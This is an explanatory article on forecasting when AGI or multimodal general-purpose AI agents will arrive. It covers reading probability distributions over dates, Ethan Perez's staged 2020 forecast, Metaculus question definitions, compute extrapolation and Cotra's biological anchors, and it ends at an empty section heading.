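# Forecasting when multimodal general-purpose AI agents will arrive

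## What a timeline forecast is, with one complete example

An AI timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date when artificial intelligence reaches a defined milestone. The usual milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a broad range of mental tasks, though exact definitions vary slightly between forecasters. One demanding version is a multimodal general-purpose agent, a single AI system that can converse, see, reason and act about as well as a person. Governments, companies and people choosing careers use these forecasts to decide what to prepare for and how soon.

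*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, covers forecasts from the heads of AI companies, published AI researchers, a public forecasting website and two panels of people with good records in predicting political events. Every group has moved its dates earlier in recent years, and the reviewer considered none of their forecasts especially reliable. No theory of intelligence predicts a date, so forecasters have to combine measured trends with personal judgement. Readers can check the result only if the forecaster shows where each was used.

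### Reading a distribution over dates

In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan (2020) defined AGI as a system that matches or exceeds humans at almost all economically valuable work. He gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2035, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2070. Each figure is a cumulative probability, meaning the chance that AGI arrives at any time up to that date. The three dates are the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of his forecast, and the 50th percentile, 2045, is also called the median. The 35 years between the 10th and 90th percentiles are an 80% interval, because Irpan gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive between 2035 and 2070.

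Subtracting the probability of arrival by one date from the probability by a later date gives the chance that AGI arrives between them. Irpan gave a 40% chance to the ten years from 2035 to 2045, an average of 4 percentage points a year, and another 40% to the 25 years from 2045 to 2070, an average of 1.6 points a year. The yearly probability is higher in the early years and then declines slowly. Most timeline forecasts have this shape because there is a limit to how soon AGI could arrive but no limit to how long it could take. The most likely single year therefore tends to fall before the median, so a forecaster can name 2035 as the most likely year and still think AGI will probably arrive later.

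A single date also hides changes of mind. In 2015 Irpan had given 10% by 2045, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. Between the two forecasts the median moved by five years, the 10% date by ten and the 90% date not at all. Irpan had become more worried about early arrival without becoming any more confident that late arrival was off the table. (Irpan was frank that the particular years came from gut feeling.)

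A forecast must also account for the probability left after its last date. Forecasters often group everything beyond 2100 into one category, "after 2100 or never". Once any probability is on "never", the forecast has no average date, because "never" has no year to include in the average. The forecast still has a median date this century as long as the category holds less than 50% of the probability. Above 50%, the median lies somewhere beyond 2100. This is one reason people in the field quote medians and percentiles and hardly ever quote means.

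Published forecasts often give only two dates, each with a probability. In February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, averaged a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. This leaves a 25% chance that AGI arrives between those dates and 50% for the time after 2033, a spread that a headline reading "AGI in 2033" would leave out.

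How much the loss matters depends on the decision. Here are two invented forecasts from the start of 2027, both with a median of 2040.

| Chance that AGI has arrived by the end of | Narrow forecast | Broad forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2% | 20% |
| 2035 | 15% | 38% |
| 2040 | 50% | 50% |
| 2045 | 85% | 57% |
| 2060 | 98% | 68% |
| 2100 | 99% | 80% |
| Left over for "after 2100 or never" | 1% | 20% |

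Suppose a ministry can pay 1 million for an emergency plan that saves 10 million if AGI arrives by the end of 2030, and nothing otherwise. The narrow forecast gives a 2% chance of arrival by then, which makes the plan worth 200,000. The broad forecast gives a 20% chance, which makes it worth 2 million. The ministry can also pay 1 million for a training scheme that returns 4 million only if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2045. The chance of that is 15% on the narrow forecast, which makes the scheme worth 600,000, and 43% on the broad one, which makes it worth 1.72 million. The ministry should therefore buy both if it believes the broad forecast and neither if it believes the narrow one, even though both forecasts would be summarised as "2040" if reduced to a single year.

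### The technology in outline

A language model is an AI model that learns from large amounts of text to do tasks such as answering questions, summarising, translating and writing code. Many work by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, to reduce its prediction errors. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, a model built at the AI company OpenAI with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any comparable earlier model. Its size was less novel than how people could use it. Developers had usually retrained a model on thousands of examples for each new task. GPT-3 could often do a new task from a typed instruction, perhaps with a few worked examples, without any change to its parameters. On TriviaQA, a test of general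 knowledge, it scored 64.3% from an instruction alone and 71.2% with examples in the prompt, beating models trained specially for the test under the same rules. For a forecaster, this was suggestive because training on one task, predicting text, had produced many abilities.

GPT-3 handled only text. A multimodal model handles several kinds of input or output, such as text, images, sound and video. Brown and colleagues listed GPT-3's lack of contact with video or the physical world as a limitation, and suggested adding images to give it a better sense of how the world works. Irpan noted that OpenAI had already trained models of the same general design separately on music and on images, and saw no good reason not to try combining text, music and images in one model. Multimodal models are now common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes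 GPT-5 as a model that processes text, images and audio. It distinguishes GPT-5 from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat window, web access and other software. A forecast's date can depend on whether it concerns one model or a system of several.

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, on a computer or through a robot. Developers commonly build one by adding software (scaffolding) that gives a model tools such as a memory and a web browser. The model proposes a step, the software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. This repeats until the task is done or the agent gets stuck. For robots, developers train vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into motor commands. In 2020, Irpan thought that GPT-3 had no notion of intent or agency, and that adding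 one by changing its training would be much harder than it sounded. That year, Brown and colleagues also expected pure prediction to run into limits. They thought that useful assistants might be better understood as taking actions toward goals, and listed reinforcement learning (training by reward) as one way to go beyond prediction.

Scaling means improving models by making them larger and training them with more data and computing power. A scaling trend is a regular relation between performance and one of those quantities or time. Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of GPT-3, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and on most tasks performance rose fairly smoothly with size. Bengio and colleagues report that a tenfold increase in training computation tends to bring a predictable gain, and that this pattern has held while models grew about a millionfold. They stress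 that these are observed patterns that may fail at sizes nobody has tried.

Even if a trend holds, it may not show when a milestone like AGI will arrive. The smooth curves describe technical measures, such as how well a model predicts text, whereas AGI concerns what the model can do for people, which may not improve in step with those measures. For example, models' ability to add large numbers jumped suddenly once users prompted them to work step by step. The forecast date still depends heavily on how much weight a forecaster gives to scaling. In 2015 Irpan guessed that half of the progress toward AGI would come from computing power and half from better algorithms. By 2020 the guess was 65% and 35%. This change was one reason for the earlier dates, because worldwide demand for hardware drives computing power more strongly than a research community of limited size can drive ideas.

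### Ethan Perez's forecast of August 2020

The GPT-3 paper appeared on 28 May 2020. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, the essayist Gwern recalls that it received no fanfare and a good deal of scoffing. Over the summer people began to play with the model, and opinions shifted. Irpan's post came out on 18 August, and a reader shared it the next day on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in AI. On 22 August, Amanda Ngo, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ben Pace opened *Forecasting Thread* (2020) there.

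Every answer in the thread had to be a forecast of the time until human-level AGI. Participants typed ranges of years and a probability for each into Elicit, a tool from the research organisation Ought, and Elicit drew the curve. The scale ran from 2021 to 2100, with a separate entry for anything later, including "never". Reasons were optional. Ngo reports in *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* that fourteen people posted distributions. The earliest median was June 2030 and the latest fell after 2100, a wide spread given that the participants had all just read about the same model. Some of the spread came from the question, which let participants choose their own definition of AGI.

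One of the fourteen was the AI researcher Ethan Perez, who forecast when a single model would be able to see, talk, act and reason, a criterion taken from a Metaculus question. The forecast is more than six years old, so its dates are not a current estimate. It is a useful example because Perez explained the reasoning behind it. Irpan offered three dates and a gut feeling, but Perez gave a route, a set of durations, a chance of success for each step, and an allowance for the whole route being wrong.

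| Part of the forecast | What it requires | Time | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prosaic route** | AGI by scaling and combining existing techniques | The three stages below, in order | 25% |
| Stage 1: language | A language model with human-level ability | 1.5 to 4.5 years, median 2.5 | 3/4 |
| Stage 2: vision | Talking about pictures and videos; solving school maths problems that include figures | 2 to 6 more years, median 4 | 2/3 |
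| Stage 3: action | Acting intelligently in the world, for example trading stocks or navigating web pages | 0 to 6 more years, median 2 | 1/2 |
| **Breakthrough route** | AGI only after several fundamental new ideas | Spread evenly over the years to 2100, with the remainder later | 75% |
| After 2100 or never | The ideas or the computing power do not come in time | Beyond 2100 | 15% of all probability, inside the 75% |

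Each duration is an estimate of how long a stage takes if it works, and the fraction beside it is the probability that it works at all. Perez could therefore think that vision would take about four years if it worked, and also that it had a one-in-three chance of failing altogether. Each fraction also depends on the earlier stages. The 2/3 for vision assumes that the language stage has already succeeded, and the 1/2 for action assumes that both language and vision have. Perez doesn't say what the ends of the ranges mean. "1.5 to 4.5 years" could mark hard limits, or it could mark percentiles with some chance of falling outside them, and anyone who wants to recompute the forecast has to choose between the two.

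The stages correspond to the gaps that Brown and colleagues had listed in their own model, which could write but could not see and did not act. That made the route a natural one to propose in 2020. Perez gave other concrete routes, such as raising agents in a simulated world full of other agents, less than a 5% chance of getting there first. Perez saw no good way to estimate when they would succeed and so included them in the breakthrough route, which, despite its name, covers every existing idea too uncertain to schedule as well as new ideas.

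Perez split the 15% beyond 2100 into three parts of 5% each. The first is for researchers not finding the right insights by then, and the second is for their having the insights but too little computing power. The third is a general allowance for over-optimistic planning, unknown problems and some leading researchers' view that AGI was very far off. The original forecast put only 5% beyond 2100, and Perez tripled it after comments from another researcher, Adam Gleave.

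Perez turned these inputs into a distribution in five steps. Perez first extrapolated the growth of language models to judge when one might reach human level, then divided the rest of the way into stages small enough to consider one at a time. Next, Perez added the durations to get a date for the prosaic route and multiplied the chances of success to get its weight. Finally, Perez mixed the two routes by summing their distributions, each weighted by the probability that the route is the right one. Ngo later proposed a similar template for other forecasters, with one distribution for the case where scaling is enough, one for the case where AGI needs a new paradigm, and one for the case where something stops it, each multiplied by the chance of that case.

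The curve that Perez posted differs slightly from the written forecast. Elicit smoothed the entries, so the probability on the curve declines gradually toward 2100, although Perez meant it to stay level. When Ngo recomputed the distribution from the written description, Perez confirmed that the new version was the intended one, but added that a flat line ending abruptly at 2100 looked a bit arbitrary.

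## Defining the event so that its arrival can be recognised

A forecast can be graded only if people can tell whether the event has happened. Each autumn the investor Nathan Benaich publishes the *State of AI Report* with predictions for the next twelve months, and the 2026 list ends with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that Benaich gave no definition of AGI, so nobody will know how to grade the prediction a year later. Benaich does grade predictions. Of the ten from 2025, Benaich marked two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, and judged any prediction with several conditions on all of them.

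Anthropic described the "powerful AI" it expected by early 2027 but set no test for whether it had arrived. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes the description specific enough to test, then argues that the prediction will probably prove wrong.

### The question Perez borrowed

Perez's criterion is a single model that can "see, talk, act, and reason". It condenses *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, a question that the Metaculus user Anthony (2020) put to the site's forecasters that January. The early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, lists four tests that a typical college-educated person could pass easily. Metaculus also runs a stricter question, with tests that only some humans need to be able to pass. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* has a copy of it from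 March 2026.

| | Weaker question | Stricter question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and audio |
| Reasoning or knowledge | At least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | An average of at least 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many fields |
| Problem solving | 75th percentile of human students on the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages | At least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a set called APPS, at the first attempt |
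| Action | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model Ferrari, or something equivalent, from instructions |
| Median in October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Median in the second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| Middle 50% of the forecast, second half of 2026 | 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 | 26 March 2028 to October 2036 |

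In a Turing test, judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a chatbot contest whose silver medal was for text-only conversation. A Winograd schema is a sentence containing a pronoun whose referent can be identified only with a little knowledge of the world. In "the box would not go through the door because it was too narrow", "it" refers to the door, but if "narrow" is changed to "wide", "it" refers to the box.

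Models have already passed three of the weaker question's four tests, according to Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI. Blockchain News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* reports that he credits GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which leaves only the Atari game.

That tally looks generous. GPT-3 scored 77.7% on Winogrande, the question's example of a schema set, according to Brown and colleagues' own paper. That is below the 90% threshold, though today's models are far stronger and may well clear it. The SAT test also requires that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, which outsiders cannot check unless the developer publishes the data. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one, since judges can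 change their questions when they find a weakness.

Mollick also credits three different models, but the question requires a single system. That system must be "unified", meaning that it can explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress while it plays the game. This rule is meant to exclude a bundle of specialist programs behind a single interface. Newer models can probably do most of what the older ones could, but somebody still has to show all four abilities in the same system.

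The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the forecasters' median was 2050 in early 2020, then October 2042, and about a year later January 2026. By the second half of 2026, the Metaculus median was September 2027. Forecasters still gave about a 25% chance to dates before 23 September 2026, although the question was open in October. The official date is the day someone first publicly describes the winning system, and the judges may recognise it only later, so a forecaster can believe that the event has already happened but nobody has ruled on it yet.

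Perez's forecast has a further complication, because Perez named one event and estimated the time to a harder one. The action stage in Perez's route involves trading stocks or navigating web pages, while the question requires only a video game. The language stage calls for human-level ability, which is much harder to achieve than fooling the judges of a chatbot contest. If a model finished *Montezuma's Revenge* tomorrow, the question might resolve while Perez's third stage was still incomplete, so anyone scoring the forecast has to decide which event counts.

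### What the stricter question adds

In the stricter question's Turing test, judges have two hours and must ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine. The robot needs general skills, not just a program for assembling one model car, although a single successful demonstration is enough. The written tests are now easy, since OpenAI's o1 models scored above 90% on MMLU in 2024. The robot requirement is the main reason to expect a later date.

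Much the same forecasters answer both questions, so the gap between the medians roughly measures how much longer they expect the extra requirements to take. In October 2025 the gap was five years and eight months. By the second half of 2026 it had narrowed to three years and two months, almost entirely because the stricter question's median had moved 31 months earlier, while the weaker question's had moved by about six weeks.

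80,000 Hours thinks the stricter definition is both too strict and too weak. Robotics lags behind other abilities, so AI might do most remote jobs, or speed up science, years before it can build the car. But none of the four tests requires a long project or a new scientific idea, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put a 76% chance on the market's creator not regarding the system that resolves the Metaculus question as AGI. Few people have traded on it and one person decides the result, but the worry that the definition is too weak is reasonable.

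### Other targets

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers for the research group AI Impacts. They asked when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, meaning that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans. They also asked about full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do the same for every occupation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that the median answers were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour.

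As 80,000 Hours objects, an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the extra 69 years are hard to explain. Many respondents had probably not thought the question through. They gave a median chance of only 10% that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2043, which is hard to reconcile with a 50% chance that it could do every task by 2047. They may instead have imagined that people would keep some jobs, such as the priesthood, after machines could do every task better, but the survey instructions were to consider feasibility, not adoption. Answers also shifted a lot depending on whether respondents were asked for a probability for a given year or a year for a given probability, so 2047 is only one of several dates that could be quoted as the expert view.

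The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts' median date was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, which they gave an 80% chance. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance implied by the median gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. If we treat the panel's medians as one person's forecast, the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

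The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, prefers targets inside AI companies. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) count an Automated Coder (AC) as having arrived when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) roughly where a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. A SAR improves on an AC mainly in research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* defines Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) as AI that matches or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of mental work.

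| Target | Physical work? | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Yes | 50% by 2047 | AI researchers, 2023 |
| Full automation of labour | Yes | 50% by 2116 | The same survey |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | No | 50% by 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | Expert panel, spring 2026 |
| AC | No | 50% by mid-2028 | Kokotajlo, April 2026 |
| SAR | No | Likely in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |
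| TED-AI | No | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |

The forecasts in this table differ partly because they use different definitions, and partly because different forecasters made them at different times. For example, SAR seems to come before AC, although a SAR should be harder to build. This is because the AC forecast is seven months older, and the group moved its dates earlier between the two forecasts.

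AC and SAR are awkward targets for forecasting multimodal agents because a system could qualify as either without understanding speech, watching a video or moving an object. TED-AI is closer but leaves out physical work, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls its own step from AI research skills to general ability very rough.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., October 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It splits this into ten abilities worth 10 points each, including vision, hearing, reasoning and memory. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57, though these scores are now more than a year old. GPT-5 earned 4 points for vision, 6 for hearing and none for storing new long-term memories. The breakdown helps forecasters see which abilities are holding a model back, and a perfect score in maths cannot make up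 for having no long-term memory. The total is less useful for predicting when AGI will arrive, because the remaining 43 points may not come at the same speed as the gain from 27 to 57, and the test leaves out physical skills.

### Choices that move the date

A forecaster who writes a new definition, or borrows one, has to settle several things that a phrase like "human-level" leaves open.

IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that people dispute both which humans set the standard and which tasks count. The arrival date gets later as the standard rises from a typical college-educated person (Metaculus's weaker question) to the 90th percentile of each profession (the Forecasting Research Institute) to parity with top experts (TED-AI).

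Requiring a single system also makes the arrival date later. Perez's wording, "a single model", is stricter than Metaculus's "single unified software system", because a product that passes work between several general models might meet the Metaculus definition but not Perez's. No published pair of forecasts isolates the effect of this requirement, so any estimate of the delay is a guess.

Including physical work in the definition pushes the forecast date back further. The gap of three years and two months between the Metaculus medians is the best available estimate of this delay, though the longer Turing test and the programming problems must account for some of it.

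The arrival date also depends on how reliably the agent must complete its tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. The 80% horizon is defined in the same way and is shorter. Suppose that the 50% horizon is four times the 80% horizon, and that both double every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April 2026. The 80% horizon would then take two doublings, or eight months, to reach the current length of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon would take longer still to reach that length.

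Defining arrival by whether agents can do a job, rather than pass a test, may delay the date further. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that the work people do inside OpenAI and Google is messier. On OpenAI's internal data, the length of real tasks that its AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If Naam is right, the gap between the dates given by the two definitions is growing.

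Cost matters because the first system to do a job may be far more expensive than a human worker. If a system does an accountant's work at forty times the accountant's salary and its price halves every year, it will take three years to reach the Forecasting Research Institute's limit of five times the salary. A definition without a cost limit would count the system three years earlier.

A forecaster also has to say whether the event is a first demonstration or something that people can use. Metaculus accepts one well-designed Turing test and one assembled car. The Forecasting Research Institute requires a product on the market, and more than half of its panel must agree that AGI exists. The blogger Zvi lists other meanings of "timelines", including the time until AI affects the physical world and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. All of these could come well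 after the first demonstration. A company might keep a capable system to itself for months, which would delay any date that depends on public knowledge.

Finally, some forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Lifland and colleagues state this condition when they say that SAR will probably arrive in 2027. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project implied in its notes that its dates allowed for slowdowns, although some members were assuming that there would be none.

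Assuming no slowdown can change the answer. Suppose that SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and that the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%, so the forecast falls below 50% without any change in beliefs about the technology. Lifland and colleagues also call for a pause in the same post. If governments or companies listened to them and SAR did not arrive in 2027, that would not show that the forecast was wrong, because it assumed no slowdown.

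### How definitions go wrong

In early 2020 the weaker Metaculus question had "Artificial General Intelligence" in its title, which now reads "weakly general AI system" instead. Forecasters had chosen tests that seemed to demand general intelligence, and models then passed some of them, or came close, without being able to do most people's jobs. An SAT score is good evidence of general ability in a teenager, who has to learn to read, concentrate and manage time before sitting the exam, but weaker evidence in a model trained on an enormous number of maths problems.

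Changing the title was reasonable because the tests stayed the same. Someone who predicted in 2020 that a system would pass them by 2028 can still be proved right. But confusion arises if people remember the label "AGI" and forget the tests. A critic could then reasonably say that the forecaster had promised AGI and only a chatbot that plays Atari had arrived, while the forecaster could reasonably reply that AGI had arrived on schedule.

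Models may also have an ability well before they pass the test for it. AI companies have little commercial reason to work on a video game from the 1980s, so the date on which a model explores all 24 rooms may depend on when someone tries. The limit on training data in the SAT requirement could also delay a ruling, however good models become at maths.

It also matters who decides whether the event has happened. Manifold will resolve its version of the stricter question on a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts, whichever comes first. The developers' statement is the weakest of these grounds, because developers have an interest in announcing AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI with professionals as they performed in 2025, so that the standard does not rise as AI makes workers more productive. However,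 its panel still has to agree that the standard has been met, and panellists' idea of AGI may change over the decades.

A forecaster may have good reason to revise the measurement that stands in for the event. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo had cut the task length required for AC, at 80% success, from three years to one after seeing how capable Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was. If the task length that AI can complete doubles steadily every four months, this change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. Kokotajlo kept the same definition of AC but changed the estimate of what task length on METR's scale corresponds to it. Readers can distinguish this kind of revision from a change in the definition only if the forecaster writes down the event and the measurement separately.

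## Extrapolating computing power to an estimated requirement

Computing power is the input to AI that forecasters can measure best, so many have tried to use it to estimate when AGI will arrive. They estimate how much computation it would take to train an AGI, find how much the largest training runs use now, and divide the gap by the speed at which it is closing. Perez's language stage relies on an informal version of the same idea, a judgement of how far and how soon models could grow beyond GPT-3.

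### The calculation

Researchers measure computation in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP. Counting FLOP alone misses much of the progress, because better algorithms achieve more with each operation. Forecasters therefore use effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms since some base year. If algorithms have become ten times as efficient since 2020, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP today has an effective compute of 10²⁷ FLOP, with 2020 as the base year.

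Both parts grow by multiplication, so the sum is easiest in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

years = log₁₀(required ÷ current) ÷ (log₁₀ of yearly growth in compute + log₁₀ of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency)

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post that looks back on the best-known forecast of this kind, gives growth rates based on data from the research group Epoch AI. Each year, training computation grows 3.6-fold (0.56 orders of magnitude) and algorithms become 3.0 times as efficient (0.48 orders of magnitude), for a combined gain of about 1.03 orders of magnitude.

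Suppose that AGI needs 10³³ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, a number chosen for illustration. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2026 benefits from six years of algorithmic progress, a factor of 3⁶ or about 730, so it is equivalent to roughly 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The remaining gap of 4.1 orders of magnitude would take four years to close, so AGI would arrive around the end of 2030.

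| Change to the example | Years from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0 |
| AGI needs 1,000 times less | 1.1 |
| AGI needs 1,000 times more | 6.9 |
| The largest run already uses 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.0 |
| Training computation stops growing | 8.7 |

The requirement is by far the least certain input, but a thousandfold error in it moves the date by only about three years because effective compute grows so quickly. If effective compute grew a quarter as fast, the same error would move the date by nearly twelve years.

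Estimates of algorithmic progress agree fairly well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, collects three. Epoch AI found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Gundlach and colleagues put the factor at around 3, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed 4. In the example, these rates give dates between late 2029 and early 2031.

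### Scaling laws

The method assumes that more effective compute brings more ability, and the best evidence for this is indirect. After pretraining, the first phase of training, developers measure a language model's loss, which is how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then working with OpenAI, found that loss falls as a power law in computation, data and parameters (the programming podcast CoRecursive reproduces the plots). In their fits, each tenfold increase in computation cut the loss by roughly a tenth. A developer can train a few small models, draw a line through their losses and predict the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

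Developers often report loss as log-perplexity. At a value of 0.99, a model typically gives a probability of 37% to the token that actually comes next, and at 0.76 it gives 47%. (The average here is a geometric one.)

However, no law connects a given loss with a given ability. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki matches the two after the fact. GPT-3.5, at a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki stresses that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He thinks more are likely to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but it is unknown what they will be.

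A forecaster can thus estimate reasonably well when a model will reach a loss of 0.69, but must still guess whether that model would be an AGI.

### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used biology to estimate how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Readers have generally treated the result as an AGI forecast. Cotra used several "anchors", each of which estimates the training requirement from something in nature, and gave each one a weight.

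| Anchor | Source of the requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The computation a brain does while a child grows up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a model that does about as much computation per second as a brain, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks to years | 15% |
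| Genome | Training a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation that animals' nervous systems have done since the first ones | 10% |
| None of these | A requirement higher than the anchors suggest | 10% |

The horizon here is how long a model must act before it learns whether it did well, which is different from METR's time horizon. A model that predicts text gets feedback on every token. A model learning to run a company might wait months each time for feedback, so it would need far more computation to get the same amount of it.

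The anchors are very far apart. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and growing up takes about 10⁹ seconds, the lifetime anchor is 10²⁴ FLOP before adjusting for machines learning more slowly than children. The evolution anchor is around 10⁴¹ FLOP. For each year, Cotra calculated the chance that somebody could afford enough effective compute under each anchor, then combined the results using the weights. The median was in the early 2050s, but by 2022 Cotra had moved it to 2040.

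Astral Codex Ten judges that Cotra's forecast got the hard parts right, coming close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would become cheaper. The forecast left out the trend towards longer training runs, which seems forgivable. Its big error was assuming algorithmic progress of 30% a year, when the Epoch-based figure is 200%.

The 30% came mainly from a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a system that nobody has built. Later research suggests that efficiency instead improves much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on an easy one like matching AlexNet, where researchers have already found most of the savings. Cotra had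 warned that this estimate was the input she had thought about least.

An error in the estimated rate of algorithmic progress affects both the size of the remaining gap and the speed at which it closes. If the rate in the example above is 30% a year, six years of progress multiply the effective compute of a 10²⁶ run by only 4.8. The gap becomes 6.3 orders of magnitude and closes at 0.67 orders of magnitude a year, which moves the example's forecast for AGI from 2030 to 2036.

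The anchors are harder to evaluate, because a requirement can't be checked until a model has met it. But forecasters can discard anchors that models have already passed. Today's effective compute is several orders of magnitude beyond the unadjusted lifetime anchor, so that anchor was too low unless current models already count as AGI. Its weight should go to the other anchors. This makes the forecast a little later, but the corrected growth rate makes it much earlier.

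### When AI speeds up the research

The formula uses a fixed growth rate. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of Cotra's model in which AI does a growing share of AI research and chip design well before it can do all of it. Each increase in that share brings the next one sooner. According to Astral Codex Ten, this change moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

The forecaster then has to add up the time for each order of magnitude separately. If four remain, the first two take the usual 0.97 years each, and AI doubles the speed for the last two, the total is 2.9 years instead of 3.9. The saving is modest because AI speeds up only the last two. It is larger if AI becomes useful earlier or the speed-up is very large.

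Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) puts the calculation inside a model of the whole economy. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can automate, automation raises output, and investors decide how much of the output to put into more chips and research. The model therefore calculates spending on computation, which Cotra had to assume, but it needs more economic assumptions, such as how easily AI's work can replace human work. Thomas Kwa of METR instead simplified a model of AI-assisted research to eight parameters. In February 2026 it predicted 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*.

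There is now some evidence on how large the feedback is. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast on certain tasks in 2026 as in earlier years, and estimated that the use of AI in research and development could account for about 80% of the acceleration. Pachocki attributes OpenAI's recent gains mostly to long-term research and investment in computing and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. The two accounts concern different companies and measures, so they could both be true. Pachocki also thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. For a forecaster who believes that, 3.0 is not a suitable figure for the yearly gain from algorithms in 2028.

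### The 2020 dispute over limits

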